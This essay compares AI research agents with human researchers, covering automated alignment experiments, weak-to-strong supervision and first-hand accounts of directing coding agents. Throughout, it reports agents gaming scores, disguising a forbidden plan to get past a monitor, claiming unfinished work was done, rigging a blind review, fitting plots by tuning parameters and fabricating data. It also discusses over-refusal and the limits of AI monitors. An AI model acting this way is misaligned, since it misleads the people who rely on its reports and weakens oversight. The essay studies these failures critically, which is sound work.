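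That acceptance is consistent with the two rejections, since the human reviewer called the paper a borderline accept and the venue was experimental. The project also had more human help. People chose the ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers they came from, and usually decided themselves when to end a failing experiment. They also edited the paper with Claude in two rounds, the second of which toned down overoptimistic claims.

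The older agents had much more trouble with engineering. They installed outdated software despite instructions to look for the latest version, and sometimes replaced the planned method with an easier one when the code caused problems. Trehan and Chopra call this substitution "implementation drift". In one project, an agent was supposed to combine two methods for planning in simulated worlds. Training had reached only 1% when it hit a time limit, and the agent switched to a simpler, standard method. An experiment like that can run without errors and still test the wrong thing, like the sparse-attention model in which nothing had changed.

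Kirgis and colleagues' agents did better at this, solving every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug. They still retreated to something easier under pressure, but now they did so by narrowing the research question. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting each time it discarded one. A narrower question is harder to detect than a simplified program, because every experiment may still match its description.

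Agents in both studies forgot earlier information. The older agents made up experimental settings instead of using the ones in the plan, and wrote up recent results without returning to the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments. The newer agents ignored the page limit and the rules about exploration, although they had acknowledged those rules early on.

Trehan and Chopra's agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, while Opus 4.8 quickly abandoned positive claims and then overstated negative ones. Better models may explain the difference, but so may the constant AI reviews, which pushed the newer agents towards caution.

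All the finished papers, including the one from the GPT-5.6 Sol rerun, reported mainly negative results. Even the accepted paper began as a proposal to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and ended by explaining why the proposed detector fails. A negative paper is easier to complete because it doesn't need a working method, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. A director could let an agent report failure, and could also check whether the experiment would have found the effect if it were there before accepting a negative result.

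## Alignment agents compared with human researchers on measurable failures

The agents whose papers the original authors rejected had to decide for themselves what counted as success. Agents do much better when people give them a score to improve. In an experiment from August 2026, Claude agents reduced all ten of the alignment failures they worked on. Human safety researchers proposed fixes for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of those seven. But the humans could not test or revise their ideas. Before the agents started, people had chosen the failures, built the tests and set limits on side effects.

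### The failures and the score

An alignment failure is behavior that a model's developers don't want, such as making up facts or helping with a harmful request. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures that researchers could already measure, including sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), jailbreaks, privacy violations and deception.

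Deception here means that a model gives a false answer because someone puts pressure on it, even though it has learned the correct one. In an example from one agent's write-up, a small model answers "Canberra" when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but may answer differently if the user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear. Teaching the model more facts would not help, because it has already learned the right answer.

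The agents tried to fix each failure in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure, and for each benchmark Chen and colleagues calculated

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A value of 1 means a perfect score, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the model got worse. The overall score is the geometric mean of these values, and it falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any benchmark. For sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. The ordinary average of the three values would have been about 36%.

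Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, its school mathematics or its ability to follow instructions.

### How the agents worked

The agents could retrain the model with any method and any data they could find or build, as long as training took about 30 minutes on one processor. But they could not use benchmark questions or copy answers from Claude or any larger model, so most methods trained the small model on selected examples of its own output.

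For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey, its own notes and the other agents' results, and chose a method. It described the method in a short paper before seeing how well it worked, so it could not later change its reasoning to fit the results. Monitoring agents checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper. After training, a separate program tested the model and returned the scores without revealing the questions. The agent shared its code and results with the other four, updated its notes and began another round.

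The agents changed their approach when a different one scored better. On jailbreaks, for instance, they at first mostly trained the model to imitate good answers. Around the middle of the run, they switched to training it to prefer a good answer over a bad one, which worked better.

### The agents against 28 researchers

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method and its data. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and tested it the same way as the agents' methods.

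The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. But on three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and stayed within the limits on side effects, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average.

On deception, six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, compared with an average of 85% for the agents across several runs. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' results. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than that idea, which means the idea closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether "20% better" means 20 percentage points or a fifth more.

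The best human idea and the agents' best method for deception are also very similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would give to the plain question. The agents added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything it was told. The human proposal included controls for the same problem and described its settings as starting values to tune, but its author never got to tune them. The agents made more than 150 attempts on this failure, so much of their advantage may have come from being able to test their ideas.

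This is the main reason Anthropic does not treat the result as a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues give another reason, that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Suppose 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 60% on a benchmark with 200 questions. The best would probably score about 69% by luck alone. If the untrained model scored 50%, that method would appear to close 38% of the gap instead of 20%. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The participants also may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might have done better with more time and resources.

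The comparison is more informative about cost. Claude cost about $4 per agent-hour, so a full run with five agents would cost at most about $960, excluding processors. One untested idea from a human cost up to $1,200 at the researchers' rate of $150 an hour. A laboratory that already had the tests could get well over a hundred tested ideas from agents for that price.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but this applies only to choosing a method once the goal is fixed. Even the unguided agents had read a survey of human research and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used variants of one published technique.

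### What people had built beforehand

In this experiment, people had already decided which failures mattered and what would count as fixing them. The agents' instructions named each benchmark and gave the model's current score and a one-line hint about how to improve it.

Chen and colleagues had also checked the benchmarks. They read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark, and kept it only if the answer key was accurate and the responses showed the actual failure rather than a misunderstanding of the test. For each failure, they chose a model with plenty of room to improve. This was sensible, but the results therefore provide little evidence about failures that are already rare.

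Using several benchmarks for each failure mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but on the others the winning models were on average no better than the untrained model.

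Limits on side effects mattered just as much, because the easiest way to make a model resist jailbreaks is to make it refuse more requests of every kind. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusals closed 80% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 29%. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

The same thing happened when twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their top version scored 48 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best version within the limits scored 22. If nobody had foreseen this problem and set a limit on refusals, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful while delivering a less useful model.

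### Whether a good score means the failure is gone

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting, such as new games or a different set of documents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of the visible benchmarks.

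A harder test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every failure, but by very different amounts. The table shows two failures for which Chen and colleagues audited several methods in three-turn conversations.

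| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method in the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the winning method moved the model's rating 86% of the way to 1. For deception, it moved the rating only 28% of the way, to 5.7, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The benchmark and rating percentages aren't directly comparable, but a model rated 5.7 clearly still deceives people.

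The middle-ranked deception method did as well in the audit as the winner, within the margin of error. The agents' later progress on that failure raised the benchmark score without making the model measurably safer in new situations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain point, or that such small models can't become much safer. They also warn that four methods on each of two failures are too few to establish a pattern.

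Instruction-following also got worse for all ten failures when the methods were applied, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, according to the paper's appendix. Anthropic's summary, though, says that the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities. The methods passed the check for side effects because each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for all ten. With only 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

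Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why better benchmarks can't fully solve this problem. Researchers can't safely put a very capable AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge what the result implies. Their judgment can be wrong without anyone noticing, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

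In the Anthropic blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say one reason to start with measurable failures is that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The benchmark does determine the score, but fallible humans chose the benchmarks and still have to decide whether a good score is enough to release a model. The paper version makes a more modest claim, that evaluations specified in advance determine whether a fix works.

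The same difficulty affects a smaller study in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But this time the agent was trying to improve the Petri ratings themselves, so Petri was no longer an independent check. Anthropic claims the new data was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but the audit covered only ten failures, and the usual procedure may also prevent problems that nobody measured here.

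### The weak-to-strong experiment

In March 2026, Anthropic's *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. In April, Anthropic tested agents in a larger experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

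Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000. The two researchers could test and revise their work, unlike the participants in the August study. But they were refining existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours.

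The agents could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked and gradually fit their methods to it, so their results on other problems are more informative than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

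Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it only as one of the best, with a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. They suspect they adapted it poorly. A single attempt can't show whether the agents' methods generally fail at that scale, but it doesn't support the idea that they carry over easily.

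Anthropic says it chose this problem because it is unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success. People again did the preparatory work. Wen and colleagues built three sets of test problems and tried to remove every pattern that would let a model guess the answer.

They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In the August study, giving five agents five different human ideas for fixing jailbreaks brought no such benefit, and the agents soon converged on one kind of method. The two studies used different models and problems, so it isn't clear why the results differ. Detailed ideas that Claude wrote in advance also did badly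 in the earlier experiment, so vague directions may help by leaving agents more freedom to find something that works.

### Attempts to game the score

In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Agents working on code wrote tests and ran the programs to find out which were right. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether their score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

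Chen and colleagues designed the August study to make such tricks harder. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could not change one answer at a time. Afterwards, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In other cases of cheating, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a best method.

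The true number could be higher, since the monitor can only count what it detects. The monitor relied heavily on agents describing their intentions in their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

Hidden tests don't catch every shortcut. Wen and colleagues found that some shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the unfamiliar problems they had set aside, because those problems contained the same patterns. Someone has to examine how a method works to discover that it relies on such a pattern. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent devising them. They expect that to change if agents are rewarded only for results, because the methods could become too strange for people to follow.

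## Accounts by researchers who work with agents

Researchers who have worked with agents for weeks or months mostly say they get much more done, but nearly all also describe work that looked finished or correct and wasn't. They caught these errors by reading raw data, comparing results with answers they already had, or knowing the subject well enough to distrust a formula. People had built the tests for the alignment agents in advance, but in everyday research the person directing the agent often has to work out what to test as the project goes along.

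### How much time they say they saved

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025, which led to a paper. In *Vibe physics*, an essay on Anthropic's website, he estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, a speedup of 6.5 to 11 times, and says that Claude sped up his research tenfold. But he doesn't now write a paper every two weeks. He keeps four or five projects going at once and tries ambitious problems, most of which he says fail. The tenfold figure comes from one well-defined problem that he was confident he could solve himself, so it doesn't measure how much more useful research he produces in a year.

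After using agents for about six and a half months, a research engineer at Google DeepMind estimated in *~6 months of "agentic" coding* that they had made him 4 to 5 times as fast at work and 2 to 3 times as fast on hobby projects. The figure for work is hard to believe if it refers to the tasks he did before. Even if agents had reduced his coding time to nothing, the figure would require the rest of his job to have taken at most 20% to 25% of his old hours. He probably means that he tries more ideas, since he mentions prototypes that would otherwise have stayed half-finished notes. These prototypes are partly Cadillac tasks, and their value depends on how many of the ideas were worth trying.

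In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher at New York University reports finishing in two weeks some coding that would have taken about a month by hand. The task was to parse programs in a specialised language and analyse them without running them. The researcher worked at least 15 hours a day, which comes to at least 210 hours over 14 days, while an ordinary working month is about 170 hours. The agents therefore saved calendar time but no working time, unless the month by hand would have had equally long days.

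Other researchers say which work has become quicker but give no numbers. Papailiopoulos (2026), a machine-learning researcher, can now get a first answer about an idea with Claude Code and a few days of computing. Previously, he put together something clumsy himself or asked a student for a short experiment. *The Land and the Edge* is a researcher's review of a year with Claude Code. Once a method works, the researcher gives Claude a repository with the earlier results and has it apply the method to a new dataset or field, which used to take weeks. The researcher also finds that models can't yet come up with good research ideas from scratch.

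None of these people did the same work without AI, and none seems to have written down a forecast beforehand. Their estimates, like Pachocki's, are self-reports and are weaker evidence than the jsdom maintainer's account, which comes from a randomised trial.

Other things changed while these researchers were using agents. Boyd Kane used Claude Code for all his coding from January to March 2026 at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, he says he made much faster progress once he switched from running 2 processors for 8 hours overnight to running 32 for half an hour. Both use 16 processor-hours, so he got the same experiments back 16 times sooner for roughly the same money. Comparing his speed at MATS with his speed before it would credit agents with some of the gain from using more processors.

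The writers also chose to publish, and people who give up on a tool after a few weeks have less reason to write about it. The DeepMind engineer would have told a very different story if he had stopped after the first month.

### What they changed after early failures

That engineer had been a sceptic until he tried a friend's Claude Code on an old Minecraft modification of his. It updated the code at the first attempt and reported that the modification was no longer necessary. At work, he then asked an agent to run five of his existing tools in sequence and report the results. It failed repeatedly, even after he listed the exact steps. He resorted to writing detailed design documents for the agent to turn into code, but sometimes the document took longer to write than the code would have, which put the task past the break-even point.

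His results improved in the second month, when he stopped using the default settings. He wrote standing instructions, gave agents different tools for different kinds of work, and let them pass small tasks to subagents. He found that switching on every tool made the results worse, because their descriptions filled up the agent's context. He credits the new settings with much of the improvement. He may be right, but he was also gaining experience during those weeks.

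The agents still agreed to almost anything. As an experiment, he told three of them to merge about fifty files of a program into one, saying that a single file is easier to read. All three did so without objecting, and two of the resulting files worked. He then rewrote his instructions to require agents to object to needless complexity, set out tradeoffs instead of silently choosing, and agree on a plan with him before writing more than 200 lines. He used to receive occasional changes of 7,000 lines with unexpected redesigns inside, but now gets smaller ones that he can review and take responsibility for. He accepts that the new rules slow the agents down.

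Written instructions helped the NYU researcher less. Claude often didn't read the specification file or forgot it partway through, so the researcher repeated the relevant part in the chat. The worst problem was the agent's habit of patching, which can produce code that passes every test the agent has seen but fails on the next file. The parser had to tell whether a word was a variable, a theorem or a definition. The agent used text patterns and crude rules for this, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable, instead of working it out from the structure of the program.

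Some text patterns were legitimate, which made the bad ones hard to spot, so the researcher began stopping the agent to inspect each one that appeared. The agent could build a better design efficiently when the researcher described it in a sentence or two, but it didn't look for one unprompted. Sometimes it identified the root cause of a bug but said that fixing it would be too much work.

When Kane directed four substantial experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws because he couldn't keep them all in his head. He settled on two at a time, with a third or fourth agent for small jobs such as drawing graphs. Schwartz manages four or five projects, but he has decades of experience in his field, while Kane was new to research. Counts of how many agents people run, such as OpenAI's, don't measure whether the work is sound, so they would not have revealed the flaws in Kane's experiments.

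### Work that agents said they had finished

When the NYU researcher told the agent to remove every text pattern from the parser, it reported that it had, but some remained. Kane had the same problem when he asked Claude to audit datasets he was building, in which a model shows some trait, such as sycophancy. Claude would call a dataset good after searching for words associated with the trait, without reading the responses. When Kane read them himself, the trait was often weak, or the response talked about the trait without showing it. He had Claude write a small program that displays the data in a readable format, and says this got him to review what he was training on.

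He also asked for blind reviews, in which a subagent would compare two datasets and guess which behaviour one of them exhibited. Claude often put the behaviour in the file name and then asked the subagent what behaviour the file contained. Claude could explain how a blind review works, and it reported that it had done one. A director who read only that report would have taken the subagent's correct guess as evidence that the dataset was good.

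For repetitive checks, Kane has Claude write a script that sends each item to another model. Claude still often looks at fewer than 10% of the items, which may be enough to notice a common fault but not a rare one. If eight of 150 responses are faulty, a random sample of 15 will miss all eight about 42% of the time. The NYU researcher found that Claude would compare one or two pairs of files carefully, then switch to a script and stop inspecting each case. The researcher now gives Claude only five pairs per conversation.

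Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed account of this behaviour in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked an agent to rewrite a program so that its parts could run without waiting for each other and could be interrupted. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. Greenblatt noticed the problem, a real-life instance of the sparse-attention error, when he tried the program and it didn't work as intended.

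In another case, agents built a set of questions meant to require two steps of reasoning, such as finding who wrote a book and then where that person was born. The first version included the answer to the first step in the question, so a model could have scored well by doing only the second. When Greenblatt asked to see some examples, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, but it pointed the flaw out immediately after he asked whether there were any issues.

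Greenblatt's usage is unusual in that he gives agents very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and often lets them run alone for a long time. He expects these problems to be much rarer when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He also thinks there is about a 70% chance that they will be greatly reduced within a year on work like his. An AI company employee who replied to the LessWrong version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* objected to its "missing mood" but not to its particular claims. Kane says his own experience was very similar.

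### Asking the agent, or another agent

Greenblatt's dataset suggests that unfinished work can be easily found by asking the agent about it. When he asks an agent whether it completed the full instructions, it typically admits at once that it didn't. But when he once asked an agent to look for issues in something that had none, it took the request as a hint that there was a problem and kept asking him where it was.

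Asking an agent to check its work helps less when it has no better answer to give. Eventually Claude found no more mistakes however Schwartz asked, although its main plot was still wrong. It also tended to stop looking after finding one error, so he learned to repeat the question until Claude found nothing new, which finds more errors but can't show that none are left.

In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advises newcomers with 30 hours for a project to let agents write all the code and to spend their own time choosing experiments and interpreting results. That is a sensible way to practise research judgment, but the only check the article suggests is to have the model that wrote the code summarise it, and to keep asking it questions until you are confident. The designer in Ma and colleagues' study who asked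 the agent to check its own work still ended up with a complete notebook whose model was circular, so a newcomer would do better to read twenty raw outputs, or run the experiment once on a case where they know what should happen.

A second model may catch errors that the first one missed. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes its use of "critic" agents in *You and Your Research Agent*. Some of these agents monitor an experiment as it runs and step in when they detect a shortcut. Once, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4 after reading the transcript. Schwartz also found that GPT and Claude caught each other's mistakes.

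Greenblatt also uses reviewers and thinks they help, but he has seen them fail in several ways. An agent that launches its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that produce a gentler review. A confident write-up can mislead reviewers, occasionally even after he has told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. They do better when he names the kind of cheating, so the person in charge still has to anticipate it.

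A reviewer who chooses among several attempts can even raise the chance of accepting one that cheats. Greenblatt finds that runs that cheat accomplish less but look better. If one run in five cheats and the reviewer always prefers a cheating run to an honest one, the chance of ending up with a cheat is 20% with a single run and 67% with five parallel runs (1 − 0.8⁵). Greenblatt once had a model merge several approaches to a task and describe how they differed. It didn't make clear that one of them was cheating, and he wasted time having it combine and tune them. When he asked, the model said it had known about the cheating.

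To keep agents from stopping early, he has tried using a checklist, a required statement that the work is complete, and a separate agent that assigns any unfinished work. Some agents said the work was complete when it wasn't. The arrangement mostly works but slows the work down and adds clutter, and with Opus 4.6 the most thorough version of the checklist did more harm than good.

### Eight scientific programs with something to compare against

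An agent's report matters less if a researcher can check its result against something the agent didn't produce. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues (OpenAI, July 2026), collects eight projects, mostly in biology, in which researchers used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software. The table shows how the researchers decided whether to accept each result.

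| Project | What the agents did | Main check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Moved an immunology model to a newer software library | Same predictions, within small tolerances | Released to users |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrote STAR, a program for RNA data | Same output as STAR for each read | Over 99.8% agreement |
| RustQC | Combined 15 quality-control tools | Same numbers on real data | Over 60 times faster |
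| HelixForge | Rewrote a tool that inserts known mutations into DNA data | Accuracy of the mutations | About 60 times faster |
| hifiasm | Sped up a genome assembler | Quality thresholds set in advance | 15% less time on human data |
| cyvcf2 | Modernised how a library is built and released | Review by its maintainers | Merged |
| bayesm | Rewrote statistical methods | Same estimates, within tolerances set in advance | 2 to 20 times faster |
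| HI.SIM | Sped up a simulator of DNA data | Identical output, byte for byte | 31% less time |

The last column shows how fast the programs run. Li and colleagues have almost no measurements of how much human time the agents saved, only the contributors' impressions.

STAR takes short pieces of RNA sequence, called reads, and finds where in the genome each one came from. Many laboratories depend on it, but nobody was actively maintaining its more than 20,000 lines of code. The team that rewrote it ran both versions on 10,000 yeast reads and compared where each read was placed, how it lined up there, how reliable the match was, how many other places it could fit, and whether paired reads fit together properly. The results matched for 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired ones, and both versions found places for the same set of reads.

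To get beyond 90% agreement, the team had to follow individual reads through both programs and find the step where the programs diverged. This work was slow and required knowing what each step was for, which fits the contributors' general report that the "last mile" took the most effort.

The remaining disagreement of about 0.1% could matter. RustQC's developers tested their program on a human dataset of 186 million reads. If the two aligners disagreed as often there as they did on paired yeast reads, they would differ on more than 200,000 reads. That would hardly affect most analyses if the differences were scattered at random, but it could change a conclusion if they were concentrated in a few genes. Agreement also doesn't show that STAR was right. A new method would need to show that, but a rewrite meant to replace STAR in existing research doesn't.

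#### Confident errors

Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss", according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. He never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work and built a separate set of tests. Many faults appeared only when his team used real data at full scale. Li and colleagues list similar errors from several projects, including changed default values and cases that a program skipped without warning. The output still looked plausible despite these errors.

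The clearest example comes from bayesm, a package for Bayesian statistics. The basic rewrite matched the original's estimates. The agent then added new methods, and their first versions also gave plausible results. But in one, the agent had inverted a control parameter, using 1/x instead of x. A separate bug affected the calculation itself, and the researchers found it only with a calibration test on thousands of artificial datasets.

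The test works because the researcher chooses the right answer in advance. She draws a true value θ* from the distribution that the method assumes, simulates a dataset from it, and has the program produce L estimates, θ₁ to θ_L, that should reflect what the data reveal about θ*. She then counts how many of them fall below the true value:

r = number of θᵢ smaller than θ*.

If the program is correct, r is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to L, so a chart of the counts over thousands of datasets should be flat. For bayesm, the chart sloped downwards before the fix and was roughly flat afterwards. Comparing average estimates can miss such a bug, for example when a program's average is right but the uncertainty it reports is far too small.

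Tests can also be wrong, and trusting them completely can make the code worse. In HelixForge, one check used only part of the data and reported an imbalance that this had caused. The agent responded by changing the main program, which didn't have that fault.

HI.SIM was the only project that needed essentially no human help after the first prompt. The agent built its own tests, but the standard was strict because every byte of the output had to stay the same. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the report, says the strongest checks used an outside reference or a measurable target. That is probably right, but most of these projects started from software that already worked, so a reference was easy to find.

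One project also shows that users may not need a new program to benefit from a rewrite. Ewels and his colleagues rewrote FastQC, a widely used quality-control tool, in the programming language Rust and made it three times as fast. FastQC's author didn't want to replace the original, so the team added the improvements that the rewrite had helped them find to the old version, which also became three times as fast.

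The eight projects are not a representative sample. Li and colleagues collected them after the work was done and did not reproduce every result. All eight used Codex, which OpenAI sells, and OpenAI staff contributed to three of them. The contributors had little to gain from reporting errors, so the errors are more believable than the successes.

### Checking a calculation nobody had done before

Schwartz wanted a corrected prediction for one point in the distribution of the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations give nonsensical results at that point, and he had no finished program to compare with. He restricted himself to giving the models written instructions, and never edited a file or supplied his own calculations.

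After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft with equations and plots that looked right. When Schwartz read the draft, he questioned a term that seemed off, and Claude replied that it had been masking a problem. Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the cause of the mismatch.

A later plot included an uncertainty band to show how far off the prediction might be. Claude should have varied three groups of settings to calculate the band, but it decided that one group made the band too wide and left it out. It then smoothed the curve because it looked uneven. The published plot looks similar, so anyone judging by appearance could easily have accepted the false one.

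The worst error was in the starting formula, on which everything else depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed the error at first, and he spent hours confirming that it was the problem. His correction was only two sentences long, so the length of his prompts reflects very little of his work. Claude then derived the missing part and recalculated the rest.

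He also had Claude run checks that are standard in his field. One uses the fact that the final answer shouldn't depend on an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce along the way. Another compares the new formula with an older, simpler calculation. The new formula in effect adds up infinitely many terms, and its first few must equal the ones physicists already know. As a toy example,

e^(−ax) = 1 − ax + a²x²/2 − …

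If earlier work has established that the coefficient of x is −2, a formula that gives 3 must be wrong, however good its plot looks. Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks like this to run, and each one exposed mistakes. Claude took about five minutes on a check that might have taken two weeks for a student who didn't know how to do it.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, and took agreement among all three models as a good sign. If each model independently missed an error 20% of the time, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But their mistakes overlapped, and he found a few places where all three had left out the same terms, including one that depends on a convention none of them applied correctly.

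Schwartz chose this problem because he could check every step. His account is good evidence that an expert can direct Claude to a correct result on such a problem. It doesn't show how someone who couldn't do the calculation would fare, and such a person might have accepted the draft on the third day.

Researchers at Goodfire found that agents are biased towards optimism. When an agent couldn't obtain the data for an experiment, it might generate artificial data and plot the trend it expected. Agents also took 100% accuracy at face value when a bug had caused it, and described an F1 score of 0.5 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal". Goodfire points out that research, unlike software development, has no test suite an agent can use to decide whether to accept a negative result or try again.

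The DeepMind engineer describes a subtler case of this. He had tried a change to a model whose benefit should have followed a regular trend as the model got larger, but it hadn't. He asked the agent whether another metric might show the trend more clearly. The agent combined several quantities with arbitrary coefficients and produced a smooth curve that supported his hypothesis, along with equations and an explanation. He calls the metric "complete nonsense" but doesn't say how he realised this.

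Checking the code wouldn't have helped, because the agent may well have calculated its formula correctly. But a formula with enough adjustable weights can fit almost any data. With results for five model sizes, for instance, a weighted sum of five measurements can usually match all five results exactly. The engineer could have guarded against this by fitting the formula to the smaller models and then testing it, unchanged, on the larger ones. He also needed to ask whether there was a trend before asking for a metric that showed it.
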